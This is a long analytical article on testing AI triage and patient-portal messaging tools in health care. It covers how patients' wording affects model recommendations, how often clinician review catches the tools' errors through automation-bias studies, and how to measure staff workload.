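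The models were also more likely than physicians to recommend care that the patient didn't need, and rewriting often made this worse. In one case, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When rewriting made the patient sound less sure about the symptoms and the lunch, all five models switched to recommending a test, referral or other resource. The physicians saw no need for one in either version.

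Uncertain wording could also lead to missed care. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. After a rewrite added only "some" and "likely", four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or any tests. The physicians recommended both each time. This is the more worrying example because a portal will receive many messages from patients who play down their symptoms.

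A model could have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on cases where the less common answer was correct. Llama was right about in-person visits in 89.5% of the original cases, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 68.6%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% or 85% on each question, which is better than the overall accuracy of DeepSeek or MedGemma. MedGemma's answers changed little when the cases were rewritten, but a quarter of its answers were wrong.

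All five models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The method is still useful to anyone buying a tool. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that they tested written cases and didn't observe clinicians working with a model. In a clinic, the tool might ask the patient with swallowing pain another question, or a nurse might notice the problem. The study can't show how often either would happen, or whether the model's confident answer would discourage the nurse from looking further.

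### Simulated patients and separate error rates

Verily's study comes closer to a real conversation because a separate program played each patient and revealed details only when the tool asked for them. The test could therefore detect a failure to ask the right question, which a fixed written case can't do. Researchers invented 800 cases using published telephone-triage protocols for nurses and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two patients under 18.

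Verily assigned five physicians to each case, and every case received at least three ratings. The physicians read the conversation and medical history without seeing the tool's recommendation. The most common rating became the reference standard, and ties generally went to the more urgent rating. Choosing the less urgent rating instead reduced urgent undertriage from 6.9% to 5.6%, but the tool failed under both rules.

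Besides the preset limits on urgent undertriage and overtriage described earlier, Verily required that fewer than 15% of patients who needed a non-urgent appointment be sent to self-care. The tool sent 56 of 305 such patients (18.4%) to self-care. This failure and the one on urgent patients would not have been apparent from the tool's overall accuracy of 83.9%.

Verily also required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to fall below each limit. To meet the 5% limit for urgent undertriage, the tool could miss at most about 11 of 406 cases (2.7%), but it missed 28. This strict rule prevents a company from passing a tool because of a small, lucky sample. Under the same rule, Duke's test of 30 cases could not have shown an error rate below 5% even if the assistant had got every case right.

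The researchers tested their employer's product but, to their credit, reported its failures plainly. The results may not apply to real patients. About 53% of the cases were urgent, a far higher share than in a patient portal, and the simulated patients had no reason to be embarrassed or to give up halfway. The tested version also received a tidy set of medical facts instead of searching for records itself. No clinician reviewed its recommendations before they reached the simulated patients, and the researchers could not measure what happened afterwards.

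Patwardhan also cites a stress test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, failed mostly at the clinical extremes, including by rating some emergencies too low. By contrast, most of the urgent cases that Verily's tool missed were ones on which physicians disagreed. A health system therefore can't assume that one tool will be safe on obvious emergencies because another was. It should test each tool on many clear emergencies and many trivial complaints, and report the results for each group separately. Patients use ChatGPT Health directly, so the stress test doesn't show how many of these errors a fixed emergency rule or a triage nurse would catch.

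### Language, age and writing style

An overall score can also hide poor performance for some groups of patients. The Southern California tool can process several languages, but the published accounts don't give separate accuracy figures for each. A health system should require these figures before launch, and testing only a random sample of portal messages won't provide them.

People who struggle with the portal send fewer messages through it. At Stanford Medicine Children's Health in California, 55% of Spanish-speaking patients had activated their portal accounts, compared with 86% of English-speaking patients, according to *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*. A sample of past messages would contain too few in Spanish, and those would come from the families who had found the portal easiest to use. Testers could add requests from phone calls and from patients who use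 interpreters at the clinic.

Clinicians who read the patient's language should rate the original message, because a translation may remove the wording that caused the tool's error. Testers can also write the same request in each language and check whether the tool gives the same answer. Fluent speakers should write these versions, because a test that relies on machine translation from English will miss expressions people use for chest pain or dizziness.

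The more urgent requests a test includes in each language, the more precisely it can measure the tool's sensitivity in that language. If a tool finds 95 of 100 urgent Spanish requests, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89% to 98%. If 1% of requests are urgent, finding 100 urgent ones would require reading about 10,000 Spanish messages. Smaller services could pool their cases with other services that use the same tool, or write extra cases, provided they report results for the invented cases separately.

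Age needs a different kind of test, because a change in age should sometimes change the answer. A fever in a three-week-old baby is much more urgent than the same temperature in a healthy adult. Clinicians should decide in advance which pairs of requests should get different answers and which should get the same one. The test should also include parents writing about their children and adults writing about their elderly parents, since the software might use the account holder's age instead of the patient's. Verily's study included only adult cases, so it provides no evidence about children.

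To test whether writing style affects the recommendations, testers can rewrite the same request in several ways, as Gourabathina and colleagues did. Besides emphatic and uncertain versions, they could include spelling mistakes, very short messages, dictated text and refill requests that mention a symptom in passing. Clinicians need to check that each rewrite preserves the medical facts. The test should also include real messages, because a language model asked to imitate an anxious patient may write more polished messages than a real patient would.

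When testers reword patients' requests, they should measure overall accuracy and also count every answer that changes. If the rewording causes the tool to miss ten urgent requests that it previously found, and to find ten that it previously missed, its sensitivity stays the same, but 20 patients would have received a different response because of their wording. Developers should read those 20 requests first, since they may reveal which words the tool depends on.

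## Testing whether clinician review catches errors

A health system might know that its tool finds 96% of urgent requests and that its staff, working alone, find 90%, but it can't tell from these figures how many they will find together. That depends on how often staff notice the tool's mistakes and how often they reject its answer when it is right.

### A tool and a reviewer with 100 urgent requests

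Suppose 100 urgent requests arrive. Staff working alone would miss 10, and the tool would miss 4. If clinicians see only the tool's alerts, they catch none of those 4. If they read every request and catch half of the tool's misses, 2 urgent requests are still missed.

Clinicians can also wrongly dismiss a true alert as nothing serious. If they do this for 5% of the 96 true alerts, they miss about 5 more urgent patients under either design.

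| | Tool's misses that nobody catches | True alerts dismissed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | – | – | 10 |
| Clinicians see alerts only | 4 | about 5 | about 9 |
| Clinicians see everything | 2 | about 5 | about 7 |

Both designs miss fewer urgent patients than staff alone, but the alerts-only design is only slightly better. If clinicians dismissed 6.25% of true alerts instead of 5%, that design would miss 10 urgent patients, the same number as staff without the tool. Without clinician review, the tool would miss only 4, but the service would have to treat every false alarm as an emergency.

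In general, if the tool misses a share m of urgent requests, reviewers catch a share c of those misses, and they dismiss a share d of true alerts:

share missed by the pair = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)d

A test of the tool gives m. A test of staff working alone gives their 10% miss rate, which is neither c nor d. Staff who find 90% of urgent requests on their own may catch fewer than 90% of the tool's misses, leaving more than 0.4 of the 4. A nurse may well misread a message that was too vague for the tool to classify correctly, and may read it less carefully if the screen labels it "routine".

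Reviewers who ignored the tool completely would still miss 10 urgent requests, because they would make the same decisions as they would without it. Reviewers can do better with the tool only if they sometimes change their minds after seeing its answer, and when they do, they will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%).

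The cited passages seem to have strongly affected whether physicians kept their right answers when the model was wrong. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer. In cases where the model was wrong, they kept 23 of 25 right answers when they thought no passage supported it, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

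The result is still a warning for tools like Duke's scheduling assistant, which cites the patient's chart. Its citations help a coordinator check the answer but may also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The study's task differs from scheduling in ways that could matter. Its physicians gave an answer before seeing the model's, whereas a coordinator may see the recommendation first. They also answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, with no queue of patients waiting. Because no group answered twice without the model, some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think.

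Other researchers have planted the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The graders did not know which group a physician was in, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*.

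Training therefore didn't fully protect the physicians, and whether it helped at all is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. A nurse who must process every alert is less free than these physicians to leave the tool's advice unread.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) later tested a remedy in a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. They received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This half's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

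A scheduling tool could show a similar warning when a second model disagrees about urgency. But if all the models misread "like a belt round my ribs" in the same way, the light would be green and the nurse would have even less reason to look again. The overall score also doesn't show how many planted errors the physicians caught.

How a tool presents its answer may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included the model's own errors.

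| GPT-4 output | How often radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 63% to 80% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 12.2 points more accurate than those without help. However, the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and its mistakes differed between formats, so some of its wrong answers may have been more convincing than others. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

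Spitzer and colleagues used medical images, which a scheduler doesn't interpret. Their result is a reason to test the reviewer's screen before choosing to show a ranked list of clinics, but it doesn't prove that such a list is unsafe.

### Shared mistakes

A physician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI tool may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether doctors were copying the tool. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random.

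When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't. The 38.8% reflects how often the doctors and the software made the same mistake independently on these deliberately difficult cases, so it can't be automation bias. Because their errors often overlap, a reviewer's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how many of the tool's errors they will catch.

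The 17-point difference could be due to seeing the suggestion or to chance (P = 0.09). The doctors included the right diagnosis among their three choices 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the researchers published the data from all 260 consultations.

A nurse's phone call resembles these consultations more than a written exam question does. Errors could overlap more when a coordinator only rereads the patient's message.

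### Drafted replies to cancer patients

An earlier simulation more closely resembled answering patient portal messages. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered invented messages from cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports that the oncologists judged an unedited draft to pose a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or miscommunicated how urgent the problem was, which is also the central risk in triage.

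The oncologists' edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the answers the oncologists had earlier written on their own. Those earlier answers averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own answers, but were less likely to tell patients to come in for an assessment. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts.

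Agreement between oncologists also rose, with Cohen's kappa increasing from 0.10 to 0.52. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Higher agreement may not mean better care, because two doctors will also agree more if both keep the same mistake from a draft.

The danger ratings apply to drafts before editing, so they don't show how many harmful passages would have reached patients. The model is also old, so its 7.1% rate shouldn't be used to predict the error rate of a current scheduling tool. But the effect of starting from someone else's answer still applies. A nurse may change the wording of a proposed reply, or the time of a proposed appointment, without reconsidering whether the patient should wait at all.

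However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in later live clinic pilots used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. This is some evidence that clinicians weren't copying drafts wholesale, but frequent editing doesn't show that they caught errors about urgency.

There is also evidence that review can work well. *For the record*, a review of clinical voice technology, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clinician correcting a note usually knows what happened in the consultation, while a nurse reviewing portal messages may know only what the patient typed. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, so reviewers may not notice when a tool fails to raise an alert.

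In a live trial of a chatbot that helped patients move from primary to specialist care, the specialists' notes showed no detectable sign that they had adopted its assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that effects found in simulations may not always appear in a clinic, but the comparison did not test whether the specialists noticed the chatbot's errors.

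### Unaided staff also make mistakes

Automation bias is a reason to reject a tool only if patients would be safer without it, and unaided triage can be poor. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians answered a triage question about a patient with chest pain before they received AI help. Only 12% chose the correct answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week.

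The study counts only the 26% as undertriage, but sending a patient for a test in two days is also undertriage if they need an emergency department today. By that definition, 88% of the physicians undertriaged the patient. One difficult question can't establish a general error rate, but it does show that a physician's judgement isn't always a safe fallback.

In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave 53.1% of children the same urgency level as physicians. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. These figures count every disagreement with a physician as an error, even by one level. The nurses also saw the children in person in an emergency department, so their figure may not apply to typed messages.

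*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review published in October 2026, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The studies it reviewed defined undertriage differently, so the range can't be compared directly with the physicians' 26% or the nurses' results. To compare its own staff with its own tool, a health system has to test both on the same requests.

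### How writing style affects human triage

Staff may also respond to features of a message that have little to do with medical need. Mitchell Tang and colleagues studied 3,619,390 messages that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, from 2021 to 2023. In most practices, a nurse or medical assistant read each message first and decided whether to answer it or forward it.

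Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees them* (2026) reports that clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name, compared with 25.7% of messages with no greeting. The intended clinician replied to 49.7% of messages of 200 words or more, compared with 21.0% of those of 25 words or fewer. Messages containing "please" got a reply from the intended clinician less often than those without it.

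Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from the clinician they had written to. Writing style accounted for 48.0% of that gap, and the subject of the message for only 5.7%. Tang told Columbia Mailman School of Public Health that style may understandably influence nurses and medical assistants who have to judge messages quickly.

Overall, 77.5% of messages in the study received a reply from someone on the care team, and 32.0% received one from the intended clinician. Patients who write "Dear Dr Tang" may know him better or have problems that he is already treating, and the records didn't capture replies by phone, so the study did not show that a greeting causes a doctor to reply. A reply from the intended clinician also isn't a measure of safety, since a nurse is often the right person to answer.

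The two published summaries also differ on reading level. Medical Economics reports that responses peaked for messages at a sixth- to ninth-grade level, while epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) states that reading level made no difference. The epocrates title is overstated, because the subject of a message did affect who replied. Clinicians themselves answered 19.6% of refill requests but 50.2% of questions about blood pressure.

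A triage tool trained on these past decisions could learn to favour long messages with a greeting, and the nurse reviewing its output might have the same preference. The nurse's agreement could then be mistaken for evidence that the tool was right. Testers can check for this by giving some nurses a request with a greeting and others the same request without it, then comparing the urgency they choose.

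### Ways to test the reviewers

Before launch, a health system can compare clinicians alone, the tool alone and clinicians using the tool on the same past requests, randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the tool. This directly measures how well clinicians and the tool perform together, but it requires many urgent cases. Testers would need about 1,350 urgent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share missed from 10% to 7%. Reviewers may also read more carefully because they know they are in a study.

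Once the tool is live, a supervisor can plant errors in the queue. Some should be emergencies that the tool has supposedly rated routine, and others should be true alerts that a reviewer might dismiss. All should use invented patients, and a separate safeguard should stop any planted booking from taking a real slot. If nurses catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%.

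Obvious planted errors will make review look better than it is, so testers should base them on requests that the tool has actually missed. It is harder to decide how often to plant them. At the first setting in the earlier staffing example, a nurse reading every unflagged request would find a missed emergency about once in 2,400 requests. A nurse who comes across a planted one every 50 requests will probably be more alert than usual.

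Published experiments have the same weakness. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced readers, but a tool wrong that often would soon lose its users' trust. The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model.

Alternatively, reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, as Chanda's physicians did. The service can then count how often they abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. This takes longer, so it is more practical for a random sample than for every request. People may also defend an answer they have already written down, so the test can make reviewers look more independent than they would be with the tool's answer on the screen from the start.

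Override rates are much easier to collect, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose coordinators reject 5 of 1,000 recommendations. The tool may have made five mistakes and the coordinators caught them all, or it may have made 50 and they missed 45. A low override rate can therefore mean either a good tool or an inattentive reviewer. To find out which, clinicians have to check a random sample of the recommendations that coordinators accepted.

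A low rate can also mean that staff don't feel free to disagree. In an opinion piece, *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Luo and Lu (2026) argue that a nurse who challenges an AI recommendation may seem obstructive unless the institution has explicitly given nurses authority to override it. A manager can check for this by asking reviewers about recommendations they accepted despite doubts.

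Time per case can reveal reviews that were too short to be thorough. A Duke coordinator who accepted a recommendation ten seconds after it appeared could not have read several cited reports. A long review time proves little, because the coordinator may have answered the phone with the screen open. Even careful reading does not guarantee a good decision. The physicians in Chanda's study had to assess every citation and still abandoned correct answers.

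Clinicians may also have good reasons to review quickly. Those surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* checked about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, but the survey couldn't show whether they skipped the rest out of carelessness or to focus on the riskiest passages. Clinicians who had seen more errors tended to check more completely. Planting errors might therefore improve review as well as measure it, if supervisors show staff what they missed.

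A second clinician can review a sample of requests without seeing the tool's answer or the first clinician's decision. If the second clinician sees either, agreement may only mean that both accepted the same suggestion, as the oncologists may have done with GPT-4's drafts. Even an independent reviewer can make the same mistake as the first, and a disagreement doesn't show who is right. For the cases that matter most, the service still needs the follow-up calls and record checks used in live testing.

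## Measuring the effect on staff workload

Staff spend time auditing samples and planting errors, and nurses spend time answering alerts. A health system that claims a tool reduces workload may have left this time out or measured something other than time, since "workload" can mean at least five things.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes | Time that everyone spends on requests | A study may time only the physicians |
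| Items handled | Messages, calls or steps | One item may take ten seconds and another ten minutes |
| Response time | How long the patient waits | Staff can answer sooner without doing any less work |
| After-hours work | Time spent outside scheduled shifts | It can rise while response times improve |
| Felt strain | How tired or pressured staff say they are | It depends on pace and control as well as hours |

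A clinic's response time can improve while after-hours work increases, as when a physician clears the inbox at 9pm. According to AONL, the editorial on the national message count warned that clinicians will answer messages after hours if they don't have protected time for the inbox.

In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), advice nurses who take triage calls say they used to get around ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves, and now typically get 30 seconds or less when lines are busy. If each call lasts 15 minutes, that change lets a nurse take 3.9 calls an hour instead of 2.4. The number of calls handled rises by about 60% and the minutes per call stay the same, but the nurse has to write the notes during the call or after the shift. The Markup also cites a 2023 survey of call centres in four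 countries, in which workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained.

### Adding up the staff time

Staff minutes are the hardest of the five to collect and the most useful for deciding how many people to employ. A complete total needs four parts:

total staff time = Σ (items × minutes per item) + review + corrections + upkeep

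The sum covers every group that handles requests, from receptionists to physicians. Review is the time staff spend checking the tool's output, and corrections are the time spent fixing its mistakes, such as returning a misrouted message. Upkeep includes labelling cases, updating rules and watching for falling accuracy. If a nurse's work on an alert is already in the first term, it shouldn't be counted again under review.

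Suppose physicians answer 1,000 messages at 4 minutes each, which takes 4,000 minutes. A tool then sends 320 of the messages to a central team that needs 5 minutes for each, perhaps because its members don't know the patients. Physician time falls by 32% to 2,720 minutes, but the central team spends 1,600 minutes, so total staff time rises by 8%.

That total still assumes the tool requires no staff time. Suppose the central team also spends 30 seconds on each of the 680 messages it passes on, physicians spend 6 minutes on each of 16 messages that come back to them, and upkeep takes an hour per 1,000 messages.

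| Minutes per 1,000 messages | Before | After, without review, corrections or upkeep | After, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4,000 | 2,720 | 2,816 |
| Central team | 0 | 1,600 | 1,940 |
| Upkeep | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,320 | 4,816 |
| Change in total | – | +8% | +20% |

A health system might still want this arrangement. Physicians save nearly 20 hours per 1,000 messages, while other staff spend about 33. The change saves money if the other staff earn less than about 59% of a physician's hourly pay, as medical assistants generally do. It won't help an organisation that has trouble hiring medical assistants.

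The example also favors the tool by assuming that every message takes a physician 4 minutes. Central teams usually take the simple messages. If the 320 messages they handle would have taken a physician only 2 minutes each, physicians save 640 minutes instead of 1,280. Physician time then falls by 16%, even though physicians receive 32% fewer messages, and total staff time rises by 24%, not counting review. The messages left in each physician's inbox are also harder on average, because the quick ones have gone.

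Much of the data for this calculation already exists. Electronic records log when staff open and close a message, and phone systems log calls. These logs overstate the work when someone leaves a screen open, and they miss questions asked in the corridor, so it helps to have an observer time a sample of staff for a week before the launch and a week some months after it. The comparison should cover every role at the same clinics, because work that has moved from one role to another will otherwise look like a reduction in workload.

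### Faster reading with the Smart Messaging Tool

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group, which built the Intelligent Navigator, also introduced the Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023. The software labels patients' messages to their clinicians by topic and moves urgent ones to the top of the inbox. Under the older system, patients picked a category themselves and clinicians received messages in the order they arrived. The group published a study of the tool in JAMA Network Open in January 2026.

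The study compares the tool with that older system and covers more than 3 million messages from over a million patients in the tool's first two years. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that the tool put 81% of messages in the right category, up from 44%. The median response time for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

According to The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, the 17 hours saved are in the time clinicians took to receive and read these messages. "Response" may be the wrong word for this, since the patient gets an answer some time later.

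In either case, the figure measures how long messages wait, not how much work staff do. Khang Nguyen, the physician who speaks for the project, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff still answer every message and now do so in order of urgency. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages are urgent, and staff read each of those 17 hours sooner. If the staff, their hours and the time per message stay the same, the 170 hours saved on urgent messages are added to the other 90, which wait an average of 1.9 hours longer. That delay is well worth it when the urgent message is about chest pain, but the reordering doesn't reduce staff workload. The published accounts don't report what happened to waits for routine messages.

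The medical group also changed its staffing by rolling out a Centralized Messaging Hub, whose clinicians handle many kinds of portal messages. TechTarget credits the combination with helping the group manage record volumes. Some of the 17 hours may therefore come from more people reading messages.

The developers also chose to accept more false positives for urgent labels. Each false positive interrupts someone, so the workload total should include the time it takes, along with the time spent on the monitoring and recalibration that the group says it does continuously.

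Nguyen told Becker's Hospital Review that the tool had been "wonderful" for burnout and professional satisfaction, because physicians now catch problems in time instead of apologising for missing them. That is plausible, and it would be a benefit even if their hours didn't change. But it is the impression of a senior physician at the organisation that built the tool, and the accounts of the study report no survey of the physicians who use it. Nguyen also said the group had looked for a financial return and hadn't found one, as one would expect from a tool that changes the order of the work but not the amount.

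### A third of messages in Northern California

Kaiser's Northern California program takes messages away from individual physicians. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that its regional team resolved 1,541,657 of the 4,835,200 messages it evaluated between April and August 2023, or 31.9%. The researchers analysed labels for a slightly smaller set of 4.7 million messages.

The study is descriptive and has no comparison group or data from an earlier period. The program began in 2019, but the labelling software was added to the record system only in May 2022. A regional team sorting messages by hand would also have resolved some of them, so without the share resolved before May 2022, it is impossible to tell how much of the 31.9% is due to the software.

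The reduction in work for physicians as a group was also smaller than the headline figure, because the 7.2% of messages that physicians on the regional team resolved only moved from one doctor to another. Moving them may still be worthwhile, since a physician who spends a morning only on messages can probably answer them faster than one who fits them in between patients.

According to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*, Liu suggested that the resolved messages might be simple queries about pharmacy hours or refills. If so, the program is closer to the version of the invented example in which physicians receive 32% fewer messages but have only 16% less work.

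The regional staff also evaluated about 3.3 million messages that they didn't resolve. At only 30 seconds each, these would have taken about 27,400 hours over the five months, or 180 hours a day. The true figure could be far lower if the software passed many of them on with almost no staff review. Liu and colleagues didn't measure staff time, so their data can't show whether the program reduced total staff time. The message count does support their claim that the program can substantially reduce the volume of physicians' inboxes. The Permanente Medical Group, which runs the program, paid for the study. One of its physicians, Jennifer Manickam, said that the group had certainly not solved the problem of message volume.

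### Fewer steps per conversation at Emory

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta tested a tool intended to eliminate repeated forwarding of patient messages among staff. In many clinics, a message goes first to a shared pool, where someone reads it and forwards it to someone else, who may forward it again. Harzand, Zia ul Haq and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-Trained Artificial Intelligence for Enhanced Routing of Patient Portal Messages*, note that one message can take seven or more of these staff "touches" to resolve. Their software labels each message as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form, then sends it straight to the staff who handle that kind.

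The researchers ran the tool for 14 days in September 2022 for volunteer physicians at four outpatient sites. They compared the routed conversations with a random sample of unrouted ones from the same period. They counted each read, forward or reply by staff as an interaction.

| Median per conversation | Routed (469) | Not routed (402) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first staff interaction | 0.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
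| Time to completion | 4.2 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Staff interactions | 3 | 5 |

NEJM AI published the study in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.4 to 2.9 fewer interactions, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Of the message tools described here, Emory's has the most direct evidence of less work, because the researchers counted what all the staff did, not just what physicians received. But interactions vary in length, so the two steps that disappeared may have been forwards that took a few seconds each, while the five-minute reply remained. Even so, each forward interrupts someone's other work.

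The result may also partly reflect who took part, because physicians who volunteer for a routing trial may run better-organised inboxes than those who don't. The routed group had more refill requests (12% compared with 5%) and fewer urgent messages (10% compared with 15%), which probably made its conversations simpler, although a difference of that size is unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers also removed outliers from both groups, and the longest conversations are often the ones that exhaust staff. Three of the preprint's five authors worked for the company Switchboard MD. Harzand and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not randomised and call for randomised trials.

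Four physicians and a nurse also had to label 40,000 messages to train the tool. At 30 seconds a message, this would have taken 333 hours. If the tool saves two one-minute interactions per conversation, it has to route 10,000 conversations to save that much time. This would take about ten months at the trial's pace, but a large health system could do it in days. Setup and upkeep therefore matter much more to a small clinic, unless it can use a model someone else has already trained.

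### Two randomised trials in China

Random assignment addresses the problem of relying on volunteers, and researchers in China have used it to test two patient-facing language models. The first paper, *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024), concerns nurses who direct patients at hospital reception desks. To build the chatbot, the researchers recorded 35,418 cases in 38,737 minutes at ten reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen, or one case every 66 seconds. About 43% of the cases were administrative, such as where to print a record, and a third were triage questions about which department to visit.

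Patients or nurses had to repeat a question or an answer in 14% of the recorded cases, and 7% involved negative emotion. At one gynaecology desk, 23% of cases involved repetition. Repetition and negative emotion are useful measures of wasted effort and strain, which a count of patients served would not show.

Yale Scientific's *Introducing Your New Receptionist* reports that in the trial, at a hospital in Wuhan, patients were more satisfied when nurses had the chatbot's help than when nurses worked alone. Erping Long, who led the research, said the technology could completely handle 95% of the responses. Patient satisfaction isn't one of the five workload measures, and the 95% figure doesn't measure the time nurses saved.

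The chatbot could plausibly increase or reduce the time nurses spend on each case. In one example from the trial's supplement, a patient asked how to print a statement. The nurse answered, in English translation, "Print at window 10". The chatbot's reply was 56 words long and included good wishes. Evaluators gave it 5 for empathy and the nurse's answer 2. A nurse who sees a patient every 66 seconds can't read out 56 words each time. But in another example, the chatbot's first answer covered two follow-up questions that the patient had to ask the nurse separately. A trial could settle this by timing each case from the patient's first word to the last.

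The other trial, by Tao, Zhou and Ding, did measure time in minutes. It tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit, suggests diagnoses and tests, and sends the specialist a report. As mentioned earlier, the specialists' notes in this trial showed no sign that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with support from staff, or see a specialist without it. The patients saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines at two health centres.

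Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher (3.69 compared with 1.73), and patients found communication easier (3.99 compared with 3.44). A specialist who has a report knows which group the patient is in, and this could influence the ratings more than the length of the consultation.

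Tao and colleagues report equivalent outcomes in the PreA groups with and without staff support, and conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously. Staff support therefore took time without a measurable benefit. PreA saved each specialist about 76 seconds per patient, so a staff member who spent two minutes helping each patient would have used more time than the specialist gained. Some patients may still need that help, since an average across two large groups could hide a few people who would have given up without it. Equivalent consultation times also don't show that the two groups were equally safe.

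The percentage of time saved may not carry over to other countries. Taking the history fills most of a four-minute consultation, so doing it in advance saves a large share of the time. In a 20-minute appointment, the same report might save the same 76 seconds, or about 6%. Health systems also have to decide how to use the saved time. If managers fill it with more patients, specialists may feel no relief.

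### Work that moves or goes unmeasured

PreA's staff support was part of the trial's design, but in ordinary clinics much of the extra work falls on people whom the evaluation doesn't follow. Online forms are a common example. A practice that moves requests from the phone to a form takes fewer calls, as the Groves did, but someone may have to open each form, match it to a record and decide who should deal with it. Suppose 100 calls used to take 4 minutes each, or 400 minutes in total. If 100 forms take 3 minutes each to sort, and staff have to phone 30 patients for 4 minutes each because the form left something out, the new total is 420 minutes. The work has risen by 5% even though patients no longer call the practice. Smart Triage avoids some of this work by booking directly, which is the strongest part of its supplier's case.

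Failed online bookings send work back to call centre staff. The Intelligent Navigator's adjusted booking rate was 53.68%, and some of the patients who did not book presumably rang the call centre. Their calls may take longer than ordinary ones because they have to explain what went wrong online. A fair evaluation would link each unfinished session to any call from the same patient over the next two days and count that call as part of the tool's effect on workload.

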